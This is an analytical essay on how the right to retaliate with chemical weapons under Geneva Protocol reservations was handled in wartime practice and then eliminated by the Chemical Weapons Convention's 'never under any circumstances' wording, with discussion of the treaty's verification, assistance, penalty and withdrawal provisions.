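The Allies' promises did not reliably restrain them either. Some evidence suggests that Britain would have gassed a German invasion force on its beaches in 1940, even if Germany had not used gas. Britain's reservation did not permit this. In 1944, when German flying bombs were falling on London, officials proposed gassing the launch sites. The planners rejected this because it would have diverted aircraft from the invasion of France, and General Eisenhower strongly opposed it.

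### Iraq against Iran

Iran and Iraq were both parties to the Geneva Protocol, and Iraq's reservation gave Iran a right to retaliate in kind, but Iran had no gas for most of the Iran-Iraq War.

In 1984, specialists sent to Iran by the UN Secretary-General confirmed that Iraq had used mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. A common estimate puts Iranian military casualties from gas at about 100,000. This figure is rough, and any count depends on when counting stops, because some of the harm from mustard gas appears years later. Grip and Hart mention a high incidence of windpipe cancer among the Iranian casualties. Iraq also gassed its own Kurdish civilians in the town of Halabja in March 1988.

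Iraq denied using gas for most of the war. In July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted it but claimed that Iran had used gas first. This was a better legal argument than Italy's, because Iraq's reservation covered exactly that situation, but the UN's investigations never established that Iran had used gas first.

Iran did start its own chemical weapons programme. In 1998 it told the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention that it had developed a limited capability late in the war to deter Iraq, had not used it, and had ended the programme after the ceasefire. American officials accused Iran of using gas too, but the evidence remains disputed. Iranian officials have also attributed Iran's restraint to the religious objections of its leader, Ayatollah Khomeini. Those objections may have mattered, but for most of the war Iran had no stockpile to use. If Iran's account is correct,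 its weapons arrived too late to show whether they would have deterred Iraq.

Other governments did little to make up for this. The UN Security Council deplored the use of chemical weapons in 1986 and condemned it more strongly in May 1988, but it addressed its appeals to both sides and imposed no sanctions on Iraq for using gas. Zanders notes that in 1987 the Protocol became the legal basis for a permanent arrangement that lets the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. In 1984, Australia proposed that countries coordinate their export controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons. Even so, a Belgian subsidiary of the American company Phillips Petroleum supplied Iraq with thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and Britain reportedly sold Iraq the same chemical in 1988 and 1989. Spring says both transfers went against commitments the two countries had made.

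### Was retaliation the reason?

Ethiopia and China lacked gas, gas masks and protective clothing. Their inability to retaliate and their lack of protection both made them attractive targets, so their wars cannot show whether Italy and Japan used gas because they didn't fear retaliation or because it was effective against unprotected troops. In support of deterrence, The National Interest also notes that Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s against royalist forces that could not retaliate in kind, while neither Israel nor its Arab enemies used it in 1973. This comparison has the same weakness if the royalists also lacked protection.

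Japan is a better comparison because the same army fought two enemies. It used gas in China for years, but not on a comparable scale against the Americans. In 1944, when the Japanese were losing the Mariana Islands, the army's General Staff asked for permission to use gas, and General Tojo, the prime minister, refused. The staff evidently thought gas would be useful, so low battlefield value does not fully explain the refusal. American troops had masks, but Japanese civilians had almost no protection, and the United States eventually had about eighteen times as much gas as Japan. Even without a record of Tojo's thinking, fear of retaliation is the most plausible reason he refused.

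American conduct in the same war shows that a country may hold back for other reasons. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate, and the United States was not a party to the Protocol. The army's Chemical Warfare Service estimated that gas bombing could cause five to ten million Japanese casualties, and General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, repeatedly raised possible uses of gas with his colleagues. The United States still did not use it. According to one account, Roosevelt personally rejected a plan to gas Iwo Jima before the landing, though other writers strongly question this. Roosevelt's public promise not to use gas first had applied throughout, and by the time American leaders were becoming more willing to break it, they had the atomic bomb.

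The European evidence has a large gap because little is known about why the Soviet Union did not use gas. It had good military reasons to use gas against the German advance in 1941, and German commanders expected it to do so. It may have feared German retaliation, remembered Russia's enormous gas losses in the First World War, or wanted to spare its own civilians in the invaded areas. Without Soviet records on the question, its restraint is not firm evidence for any of these explanations.

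Four wars are too few to separate causes that usually occur together, but they do show that a legal right to retaliate did not protect a state without chemical weapons. There is direct testimony that the threat of retaliation mattered to Germany after 1942, but not that it was enough by itself. The European war also does not prove that two sides with gas will always deter each other, since a German victory on the beaches of Normandy, or a more determined group of politicians around Hitler in 1944, might have led to a different outcome.

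It is even harder to credit the reservations themselves with keeping gas out of the war. Germany and the United States had none during the war, yet both were prepared to retaliate. The reservations may have mattered more for peacetime planning. SIPRI points out that governments could regard a stockpile for retaliation as both insurance and a way of enforcing the Protocol. But other states could not easily tell such a stockpile from preparations for a first attack. At the end of 1939 each of the main belligerents wrongly suspected its enemies of being ready to start a gas war, and all were building up stockpiles in response.

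## Why did the Chemical Weapons Convention's negotiators choose "never under any circumstances"?

The phrase came from the talks on biological weapons. On 10 July 1969, Britain put a draft convention before the disarmament committee in Geneva under which each party would undertake "never in any circumstances" to engage in biological methods of warfare. Britain still had its own reservation to the Geneva Protocol, but in a working paper of August 1968 it had listed such reservations among the Protocol's weaknesses.

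The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 kept the phrase but applied it to possession. Under Article I, the parties may never in any circumstances develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The article does not mention use, which the negotiators left to the Geneva Protocol. A state with a reservation like France's could therefore join the new treaty and keep its right under the Protocol to retaliate with biological weapons, even though the new treaty barred it from having any.

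The Chemical Weapons Convention applies "never under any circumstances" to both possession and use. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* traces the wording to the Biological Weapons Convention. The negotiators agreed on it only in the last two years of the talks, partly because the United States and France wanted to keep a right to retaliate.

### Why a ban on possession leaves nothing to retaliate with

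A state that wants to retaliate with chemical weapons must either own some before the attack or obtain some afterwards. The Geneva Protocol permits both. As Bernauer notes, a country with a retaliation reservation but no chemical weapons could still make or acquire some after an attack and use them on the attacker. A ban on possession rules out keeping a stock in advance. The words "under any circumstances" also rule out starting production after an attack, because the victim remains bound by the ban. Without those words, a government could more easily argue that the enemy's breach had ended the agreement between them, as Zanders argues it would under the Protocol.

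This reasoning holds only once the weapons have been destroyed. The Biological Weapons Convention gave its parties nine months to destroy their stocks, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's negotiators expected destruction to take ten years. Their draft prohibited dumping the weapons in water, burying them or burning them in open pits, so countries with stocks would need specially designed plants with expensive safety measures. During that time, some parties would still own large amounts of gas while most had none.

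Most of the dispute over retaliation was about this decade. Bernauer observes that a right to retaliate in kind would make little sense afterwards, provided all the significant possessors had joined.

### Agreeing to ban use a second time

Governments negotiated the treaty by consensus at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Conference and its predecessors had discussed a complete ban on chemical weapons since 1961. By 1980 the delegations understood that the treaty would cover development, production and stockpiling, but they had not yet agreed that it should also forbid use, which the Geneva Protocol already banned.

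One argument against including use in the convention's prohibitions was that a ban on it would be unnecessary once every stockpile had been destroyed. Bernauer finds this unconvincing and reports that delegates seldom made the argument. It also did not account for the ten years in which the stockpiles would still exist, or for the possibility that a party might hide some of its weapons.

In 1983 the delegations agreed in principle to include a ban on use, but six years later they still had not settled the wording. One obstacle was the old American exception for irritants and herbicides, and the other was the Geneva Protocol reservations that kept a right to retaliate. A treaty that banned only possession could have left those reservations in place, as the Biological Weapons Convention did, but a new ban on use had to either allow retaliation or forbid it.

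Sweden also wanted to ban military preparations for using chemical weapons, such as planning, organisation and training. It worried that a state that had kept up its preparations could leave the treaty and quickly acquire a full chemical capability. Critics replied that inspectors could hardly verify such a ban, and that training to use gas overlaps with training to survive it. The United States proposed its own wording for the ban. The final treaty includes such a ban, so a party may not keep units trained and ready to retaliate with gas.

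### Would the old reservations survive?

The negotiators worked from a rolling text, a shared draft revised from 1984 to 1992. By 1989 it contained a clause providing that nothing in the Convention would impair states' obligations under the Geneva Protocol. Some delegations, including Canada, Sweden, Pakistan and Egypt, thought general treaty law made such a clause unnecessary. The United States proposed that states bound by both treaties affirm that the new ban on use "supplements" their duties under the Protocol. Another proposal would have left parties' "rights and obligations" under other compatible agreements unaffected.

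According to Bernauer, governments that wanted to keep their reservations argued that a clause protecting their "rights" under the Protocol would protect the right to retaliate.

The United States and France were among these governments. They wanted to keep their reservations at least until the end of the destruction period. They argued that the threat of retaliation would deter non-parties as well as parties that broke the treaty. They also appealed to the principle of undiminished security, meaning that joining the Convention must not leave a state less safe.

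All delegations accepted that principle but understood it differently. The United States and the Soviet Union thought mainly about each other's stockpiles. France worried about both countries and about other states suspected of having gas. Many developing countries, especially in the Middle East, thought about their neighbours, and some cared more about getting masks and protective clothing than about a right to retaliate.

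A majority, with members from every political group in the Conference, held that the reservations would cease to exist when the Convention took effect. They gave three reasons:

- **The later treaty prevails.** They cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, in particular Article 30, on successive treaties about the same subject, and Article 59, on when a later treaty ends an earlier one.
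- **Retaliation would defeat the treaty's purpose.** The aim was to make any use of chemical weapons impossible, and a clear ban on use left no room for exceptions.
- **The exception would create unequal rights.** Only some parties would be able to use it, which made it discriminatory.

The third objection is convincing because a right to retaliate would have been worthless to most of the states that had it. The Convention would bar its parties from making or acquiring chemical weapons as soon as it entered into force for them, so only states that already had the weapons could retaliate with them. Under the Protocol, a state without a reservation could at least rely on its enemy's reservation and then obtain the weapons, but the Convention would have left it no lawful way to obtain them.

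The rule that a later treaty prevails would not have overridden the Protocol's reservations in every case. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the later treaty prevails between states that are parties to both. Between a state that has joined both treaties and one that has joined only the Protocol, the Protocol still governs, along with any reservations to it. Article 59 does not change this, because it applies only if all the parties to the earlier treaty conclude the later one. The United States and France worried, among other cases, about an attack by a state outside the Convention. Because the later-treaty rule alone would not have forbidden them to retaliate against such an attack, the Convention needed wording that covered the use of chemical weapons against non-parties.

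Keeping the reservations also posed a practical problem. The draft put declared stockpiles under permanent international monitoring until they were destroyed, and it was unclear how a state could retaliate with weapons that inspectors were guarding. France proposed to solve this by keeping some of the weapons hidden.

The Soviet Union had no clear position. Bernauer expected it to keep its reservation if the United States insisted on keeping its own, because both powers treated security as a matter between the two of them.

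### France's security stockpile

In February 1987 Jean-Bernard Raimond, the French foreign minister, told the Conference that France might acquire a limited chemical arsenal as a deterrent. He referred to the commitments France made when it signed the Geneva Protocol and said it would use such weapons only in retaliation. The French parliament also passed a five-year defence plan that included a chemical capability. France had previously relied on nuclear weapons to deter chemical attacks.

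France then proposed that every party to the Convention have the right to a "security stockpile". This would be a militarily significant amount of gas, kept at up to five undeclared sites. Figures of 1,000 to 2,000 tons were under discussion. A party that had no such stockpile could produce one after joining, at a single plant open to international inspectors. All parties would destroy their security stockpiles in the last two years of the ten-year period.

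France's main argument was that the draft's destruction schedule would disarm states with small stockpiles years before those with large ones. The draft required each possessor to destroy at least one ninth of its original stock in each of nine annual periods. If one state started with 36,000 tons and another with 1,800, after five periods the first would still have 16,000 tons, while the second would have 800, less than the smallest amount France considered militarily significant. After eight periods, the first would still have 4,000 tons. France added that a small stockpile would deter violations during the destruction period and encourage hesitant governments to join.

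France considered two other solutions. The United States and the Soviet Union could destroy part of their stocks before the Convention took effect, or they could destroy an agreed share in its first five years, before smaller possessors had to start. France thought neither was likely to win agreement, although West Germany and Italy later formally proposed a version of the second.

Most delegations rejected the French plan. The draft Convention required all production of chemical weapons to end as soon as it took effect. The French plan would have let states without chemical weapons start making them legally, so the treaty could have increased the number of countries that had them. Critics also thought that hidden stocks would make inspection harder. Some observers took the proposal as a sign that France already had chemical weapons or intended to make them, which would have given it an interest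 in protecting small stockpiles.

President François Mitterrand withdrew the plan for a hidden stockpile at the UN General Assembly in September 1988. He said that France had no chemical weapons and would give up any possibility of producing them when the Convention took effect, but he kept the option of producing them before then. He later said that if France had the technology and the money, "We will not deprive ourselves of any type of weapon held by other powers". At the end of 1989, Bernauer still listed France among the states that wanted to keep their reservations.

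### The Paris Conference of 1989

France also hosted a conference on the Protocol in Paris from 7 to 11 January 1989. Mitterrand wanted states to reaffirm their commitment not to use chemical weapons and to support the talks in Geneva. Eleven states joined the Protocol around this time, including North and South Korea, and two states withdrew their reservations. By December 1989, 67 states had declared that they had no chemical weapons, and many had done so at the conference.

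The participants did not condemn Iraq, which had used gas as recently as the previous year. They had agreed beforehand not to use the meeting to accuse Iraq or Libya, because they wanted all the important countries to attend. This was not reassuring to a government considering giving up retaliation.

Some Arab states at the conference also set a different kind of reciprocity condition, saying they could not renounce chemical weapons while Israel was allowed to keep nuclear ones. Most other countries replied that the two kinds of weapon differed too much in destructive power for one to deter the other. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France were among those that blocked any mention of the link in the final document.

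### The American plan to keep 2 per cent

In September 1989, President George H. W. Bush told the UN General Assembly that the United States would destroy 98 per cent of its chemical weapons within eight years of the Convention taking effect, if the Soviet Union also joined. The United States would destroy the last 2 per cent by the tenth year, but only if all states capable of having chemical weapons had joined.

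According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the chief Soviet arms control negotiator, Viktor Karpov, replied the next day that Moscow was prepared to eliminate any amount the two sides agreed on, "even 100%". The Soviet Union seemed willing to accept the timetable but not the condition on the last 2 per cent. In June 1990 the two countries signed a separate agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each.

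The main proposals would have left states with gas for very different lengths of time.

| Plan | What a party could keep | When it would have to give up the last of it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal annual shares | A shrinking part of its original stock | Tenth year |
| West Germany and Italy | The largest possessors would first come down to an agreed level over five years; all would then destroy the rest in equal steps | Tenth year |
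| France, 1987 | A security stockpile of about 1,000 to 2,000 tons, newly made if necessary | During the last two of the ten years |
| United States, 1989 | 2 per cent of its original stock | When every capable state had joined, perhaps never |

Of the four plans, only the American one had no fixed end. It also did not define a "capable" state. Any country with a modern chemical industry could arguably qualify, and if even one stayed out, the United States could have had a reason to keep its last 2 per cent.

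The Arab position at Paris made this problem worse. If an Arab state refused to join until Israel gave up its nuclear weapons, and the United States refused to finish destroying its gas until that state joined, destroying the last of the American stockpile would depend on nuclear disarmament in the Middle East. Egypt and North Korea had still not joined the Convention decades after it took effect, so the American condition would probably not have been met.

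### The American decision of May 1991

On 13 May 1991, Bush dropped both the US demand to keep 2 per cent of its chemical weapons stocks and its reservation of the right to retaliate. *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (Bush, 1991) renounced the use of chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation, against any state", from the Convention's entry into force. It also committed the United States "unconditionally" to destroying all its stocks within ten years of that date.

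The words "including retaliation" removed the exception in the American reservation, and "against any state" extended the promise to countries outside the Convention. But the promise would apply only once the Convention was in force, so until then the United States could still use gas in retaliation for a gas attack.

This condition was much easier to meet than the one it replaced. Under the draft of August 1992, the Convention would enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature. So Iraq, Libya or North Korea could no longer delay American disarmament by not joining.

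The United States still wanted to pressure countries that refused to join, but it now proposed to do so by barring parties from trading materials related to chemical weapons with states outside the Convention. Bush also promised sanctions against violators and called for a target date for finishing the talks, with the Conference in continuous session if necessary.

Bush's stated reasons were the Gulf War, which had ended less than three months earlier, and the need to speed up the negotiations. He said the war had shown that unscrupulous governments would threaten people with chemical weapons as long as such weapons existed. Renouncing retaliation, he said, would show that the United States was committed to the ban, and he hoped it would lead others to do the same. He did not say that retaliation in kind had become useless or that the 2 per cent plan had been a mistake.

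Other reasons are plausible but must be inferred from the circumstances. Iraq had not used gas against the American-led coalition, whose forces were so superior that they had little need of gas to punish an attack. American law already required the country to destroy about 90 per cent of its older chemical weapons by 1997, regardless of the negotiations in Geneva. The Soviet offer had also removed much of the case for keeping gas as a counterweight to Soviet gas. All three would have made the right to retaliate in kind less valuable to the United States, but Bush mentioned none of them in his statement, and internal records would be needed to show how much each one mattered.

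A government that gave up retaliation with gas could still retaliate with conventional or nuclear weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms* urged the Bush administration to deter chemical attacks by threatening to retaliate. The administration could follow that advice with those other weapons and still keep Bush's promise.

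### How the others followed

Bush told his negotiators to act on the new policy at the session that began on 14 May 1991. A year later, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the chairman of the chemical weapons committee credited "compromises and concessions in summer 1991" with making the basic duties "unreservedly comprehensive". He did not name the governments that made the concessions, but the date fits the American decision.

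France must have changed its position between the end of 1989, when it still wanted to keep its reservation, and August 1992, when the negotiators completed a text with no exception for retaliation. The chairman's note does not give the date of the change or the reason for it. Mitterrand had said that France would not go without a weapon that other powers held, which may explain the change. Once the two largest possessors had offered to destroy all their chemical weapons, that principle no longer gave France a reason to keep the option of having its own. France would also have had to defend the right to retaliate without American support.

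If these explanations are right, the states still cared about what their rivals did, and reciprocity helped produce a treaty whose duties do not depend on it. The Soviet Union's position had depended on the American one from the start. The United States went first after a Soviet offer, and the other two had tied their positions to those of the main possessors.

The talks nearly ran into trouble again in February 1992, when Russia's foreign minister told the Conference that his country might not be able to destroy its weapons within ten years. The negotiators kept the ten-year deadline but let possessors start later, destroy less at first and, in exceptional cases, ask for an extension. Under the final timetable, a possessor must destroy 1 per cent of its most dangerous chemical weapons within three years, 20 per cent within five and 45 per cent within seven.

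This made France's old problem worse. A state that started with 36,000 tons could still have 19,800 after seven years. Under the earlier draft, it would have had at most 12,000, even if the nine annual periods began as late as allowed, a year after the Convention took effect. If undiminished security required a right to retaliate while other states still had gas, the case for that right was now stronger than in 1987. The negotiators still left it out. The chairman instead described help for victims and measures against violators as safeguards in case a state broke its basic duties.

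### What Articles I, XIII and XXII settle

By 22 June 1992 the phrase was in place. In that day's version of the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to do any of the following:

- develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or keep chemical weapons, or transfer them to anyone;
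- use them;
- engage in military preparations to use them;
- help, encourage or induce anyone else to do what the treaty forbids to its parties.

The 10 August version has exactly the same Article I, although the drafters were still revising other parts, including the preamble. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Fitzwater, 1992) dates the treaty's completion to 7 August.

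Under Article I, a party remains bound even if another state, including a non-party, uses chemical weapons against it, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. This removes the two main exceptions in the old reservations, the parties-only clause and the release clause. The ban also covers civil wars and other internal conflicts, which the Protocol does not. The rule against helping others bars a party from asking an ally outside the Convention to retaliate with gas on its behalf.

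The words "never under any circumstances" do not appear in the article's separate paragraph forbidding the use of riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare. The negotiators agreed on that paragraph only in the last weeks of the talks. Nothing in it makes the ban depend on what an enemy does, but it lacks the express wording that rules out retaliation with other chemical weapons.

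Under Article XIII of the final treaty, nothing in the Convention may be interpreted as limiting or detracting from the *obligations* that states have assumed under the Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention. The article does not mention rights, so governments that had hoped to preserve a right to retaliate through the phrase "rights and obligations" did not get the wording they needed.

Reservations to the Protocol permit a state to retaliate but never oblige it to. A state that never uses gas therefore complies with both treaties. Because the two do not conflict, a government could not justify retaliation by arguing that Article XIII gives priority to the Protocol and any reservations to it.

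The majority had claimed that the reservations would disappear when the Convention took effect, but no article cancels them. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the new treaty "complements" the Protocol and does not replace it. The reservations therefore remained on record with the depositary in Paris until governments withdrew them, even though a party to the Convention could no longer lawfully act on them by using chemical weapons.

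Unlike the Protocol, the Convention forbids reservations to any of its articles (Article XXII), so a government that wanted to keep a right to retaliate with gas could not join. States may make reservations to the technical annexes only if these are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

The delegations agreed that a state that left the Convention would still be bound by the Protocol, as Article XVI confirms, but they did not settle whether its old reservation would apply again. Governments that wanted to keep their reservations thought it should, while those that believed the Convention would override the reservations thought the Protocol should then apply without them. Article XVI refers only to the obligations that a state has "assumed" under the Protocol. Unless it had withdrawn its reservation before leaving the Convention, a state that joined the Protocol with one could therefore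 argue that it had never assumed a duty not to retaliate and had regained the right to do so.

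## What protects a state that has given up retaliation in kind?

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention gives up its chemical weapons and the right to retaliate with them, so it needs another reason to expect that it won't be attacked with them. The treaty is meant to provide one by disarming the other parties, sending inspectors to check on them, helping victims, punishing offenders and restricting what non-parties can buy. Members also remain free to answer a chemical attack with other weapons. NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts* reproduces the articles that set up most of these arrangements.

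### Destroying the stockpiles

The Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out its inspections. The treaty's Verification Annex contains the detailed rules on destruction. Under the relevant part, OPCW's *Declarations*, the order of destruction follows "the principle of levelling out" and takes account of states' interest in undiminished security.

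The annex sorts chemical weapons into three categories. Category 1 covers weapons based on the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents and mustard gas. States that held these weapons had ten years to destroy them, with minimum shares due at fixed dates. Category 2 covers weapons made from other chemicals, and Category 3 covers empty munitions and equipment. States had to destroy everything in these two categories within five years, in equal annual steps.

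"Levelling out" overstates the effect, because every possessor had to destroy the same percentages of its stockpile. The imbalance that had worried France could therefore last until the final phase, although the gap in tons would shrink.

The rules on storage did more to rule out retaliation while stockpiles awaited destruction. A party may move its weapons out of storage only to destroy them. Inspectors monitor maintenance, and the party may not replace the chemical agent or the munition bodies, so the stockpile can only age and shrink.

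The OPCW could extend the ten-year deadline for destroying chemical weapons to at most fifteen years after the Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. The United States missed that limit by eleven years, destroying its last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The period in which some parties had gas and others had none therefore lasted twenty-six years instead of the ten the negotiators had expected.

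NACWC, the Indian government office responsible for the Convention, puts the total chemical agents declared by eight states at 72,304 metric tonnes. All of these agents have now been destroyed.

That total includes only what states declared. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries helped to destroy. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* (2026), an analysis on a Polish defence news site, reports that the OPCW still does not consider the Syrian declaration complete. Of the 26 problems inspectors have raised since 2014, 19 remain open, and these may involve substantial quantities of agents and munitions. In May 2026, well over a year after President Bashar al-Assad's fall, OPCW experts found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. That August, Syria destroyed 42 unfilled aerial bombs under OPCW supervision.

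### Inspections

Within 30 days of joining the Convention, each party must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors then check the declaration on site and keep returning until the weapons and plants are gone. They also visit civilian chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses.

These routine inspections mainly cover what a state has declared. Under Article IX, any party may also request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory. The OPCW's director-general must notify the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 member states, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state may take part in that decision.

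The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Spring, writing against the treaty in 1996, pointed out that the state could remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples. This arrangement, known as managed access, was a British compromise that the United States accepted after first demanding inspections anywhere and at any time. Spring also quoted James Woolsey, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency, who told senators in 1994 that he did not have high confidence in the United States' ability to detect violations, "especially on a small scale".

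Small-scale cheating is less dangerous to an army than Spring suggests. When France proposed its security stockpile, it thought that about 1,000 tons of gas was the minimum for military significance, and a programme of that size is harder to hide than a laboratory. But a few tons of nerve agent could kill a great many unprotected civilians.

No party requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so its strongest tool for finding hidden weapons has never had a real test. Syria shows some of what ordinary inspections can achieve against an uncooperative government. Inspectors noticed early that Syria's declaration was inconsistent, but they could not find much of what was missing until the government fell.

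### Help for victims

Article X gives a party the right to assistance if another state has used chemical weapons against it, or riot control agents as a method of warfare. A party may also ask for assistance when it is threatened by actions "of any State" that the Convention forbids to its parties, including actions by non-parties.

The help consists of alarms, masks, protective clothing, decontamination equipment, antidotes, medical treatment and advice. It does not include weapons or troops. Every party must contribute in at least one of three ways: by paying into a voluntary fund, by agreeing with the OPCW in advance to supply help on demand, or by declaring what it might provide.

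The article sets a tight timetable:

1. The director-general passes the request on to states that have volunteered emergency help within 12 hours.
2. The director-general opens an investigation within 24 hours and reports within a further 72.
3. The Executive Council meets within 24 hours of receiving the report.
4. The Council decides on additional help within another 24 hours, by simple majority.

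The whole process should therefore take no more than six days, unless the investigators need more time. If there is already enough proof that victims need urgent help, the director-general can send emergency aid without waiting for the Council.

Ethiopia and China were so exposed in the 1930s because they lacked protective equipment. A well-protected army is a less attractive target even if it cannot reply in kind. Nerve agents can kill within minutes, so a state that expects such an attack cannot rely on outside help that takes six days to arrive. It needs its own masks and antidotes beforehand, and Article X confirms its right to develop and buy them.

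### Penalties

Article XII lets the parties respond to violations in stages. The Executive Council first asks the offending state to correct the problem by a set date. If the state does not, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has one vote, may suspend some of that state's rights. For violations that could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures, such as trade sanctions. In the most serious cases, it must refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

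No single state can block the Conference, because a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough if members cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. But the Conference can only recommend collective measures, so each government decides for itself whether to adopt them. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto them.

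Syria shows how slowly these penalties can work. According to a news agency report in the Hindustan Times, *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026), the OPCW took the unprecedented step of suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021 after finding that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. Assad stayed in power for more than three years after that. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July 2026, once a new government was cooperating.

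States are harder to protect when the violator has a veto. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which Britain delivered in November 2026, calls Russia the gravest threat to the Convention. It accuses Russia of using a nerve agent in England in 2018 and riot control agents against Ukrainian troops, and asks the OPCW to identify those responsible. Russia denies such accusations. Even if the OPCW confirmed them, Russia could veto any Security Council sanctions.

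Spring had predicted this problem in 1996. His example was the Biological Weapons Convention. From the early 1980s, the United States suspected the Soviet Union of violating it but never took a complaint to the Security Council because, according to Spring, Moscow would have vetoed any action.

### Limits on trade with non-parties

The Convention had 193 parties in November 2026, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

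The Verification Annex restricts which chemicals parties may transfer to states outside the Convention. The monitored chemicals fall into three lists, or schedules. Parties may not transfer Schedule 1 chemicals, which include the main nerve agents, to non-parties. Since April 2000 the ban has also covered Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some industrial uses but pose a significant risk. Non-parties may still receive Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, if they certify that they will use them only for permitted purposes.

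Western companies sold Iraq thiodiglycol, a mustard gas ingredient, in the 1980s. The informal export controls of that period left enforcement to each government. The Convention lists thiodiglycol on Schedule 2, bans its sale to non-parties, and requires each party to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do what the treaty forbids.

The trade limits make it harder to build an arsenal from imports and give hesitant governments a commercial reason to join. They are less effective against a country that can make the ingredients itself.

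### Replies by other military means

The Convention does not restrict conventional weapons. A party attacked with chemical weapons keeps its right of self-defence under the UN Charter and may bomb the units that fired the gas and the depots that supplied them, as long as it follows the laws of war. The Convention does not mention nuclear weapons, so any limits on a nuclear response come from other law.

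The threat of conventional force had a visible effect in 2013. The United States and its allies threatened Syria with air strikes after a chemical attack near Damascus that, according to American intelligence, killed more than 1,000 people. Syria denied responsibility, but under American and Russian pressure it agreed to join the Convention and hand over its chemical weapons. It gave up most of its stockpile but hid part of its programme and went on using chemical weapons.

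This form of protection favours strong states and those with strong allies. Ethiopia, for example, could not have punished Italy in 1935 either by conventional means or with gas.

### An attack with nerve agent

Suppose that A and B are both parties to the Convention, and B's artillery fires shells filled with sarin into a town in A.

State A may return fire immediately with conventional weapons and ask its allies to do the same. It may ask the director-general for help, who can send antidotes and protective equipment while investigators establish what happened. It may demand a challenge inspection of the depot in state B that it thinks the shells came from. It may also ask the Executive Council and the Conference to act against B, and appeal to the Security Council.

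However badly B behaves, A may not:

- make, buy or borrow nerve agent, or train its troops to use it;
- fire back any sarin shells it captures, because Article IV requires it to report, secure and destroy them;
- use weapons from its own stockpile, if it has not finished destroying one;
- encourage an ally outside the Convention to use gas on its behalf;
- use tear gas to drive B's soldiers out of their trenches.

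A might argue that Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties entitles it to suspend the Chemical Weapons Convention between itself and B. But Article 60 does not displace a treaty's own provisions on breach, and Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains such provisions. They allow the parties to suspend the offender's rights but do not release the victim from its duties. Given this and the words "never under any circumstances", A's case is very weak.

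If the shells come from N, a non-party, A's duties are the same. A can still get help under Article X and fight back with conventional weapons, but the Convention offers much less leverage over the attacker.

| Protection | B, a party, attacks A | N, a non-party, attacks A |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to destroy its gas | B has one and has broken it | N has none under the Convention |
| Inspections in the attacker's territory | Routine and challenge inspections | None without N's consent |
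| Help for A under Article X | Yes | Yes |
| Suspension of treaty rights | Possible | N has no rights to lose |
| Recommended collective measures | Possible | Arguable |
| Limits on chemical trade | Only if the parties adopt them as a penalty | Already in place |
| Action by the Security Council | Possible, subject to a veto | Possible, subject to a veto |
| Conventional reply by A | Yes | Yes |
| Gas reply by A | No | No |

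Whether Article XII allows collective measures against N is open to argument. The article refers to activities "prohibited under this Convention" without saying that a party must have carried them out, but a treaty's prohibitions do not strictly apply to a state that never joined it.

A could also ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, under the arrangement that grew out of the Iran-Iraq War. The Verification Annex requires the OPCW to cooperate in such cases and to lend its resources if the Secretary-General asks. The investigators would need N's permission to enter its territory, but they could examine victims and shell fragments in A.

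N might still be breaking the law. If N is a party to the Geneva Protocol, as North Korea and Egypt are, and A is too, the attack violates the Protocol. Either way, the attack probably violates customary international law.

### Leaving the Convention

Under Article XVI, a party may leave the treaty if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give 90 days' notice, describing those events, to all the other parties, the Executive Council, the UN Secretary-General as depositary, and the Security Council.

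A nerve agent attack would clearly meet this test, and nobody else has to agree that it does. A critic could therefore object that the right to withdraw restores the old reciprocity condition. A state promises never to use gas under any circumstances, but if an enemy uses gas against it, the state can withdraw from the Convention and then reply in kind.

The objection is partly right, because "never under any circumstances" binds a state only while it remains a party, and another country's conduct can lead it to withdraw. But withdrawal is a much less effective way to allow retaliation than a release clause in a reservation to the Protocol.

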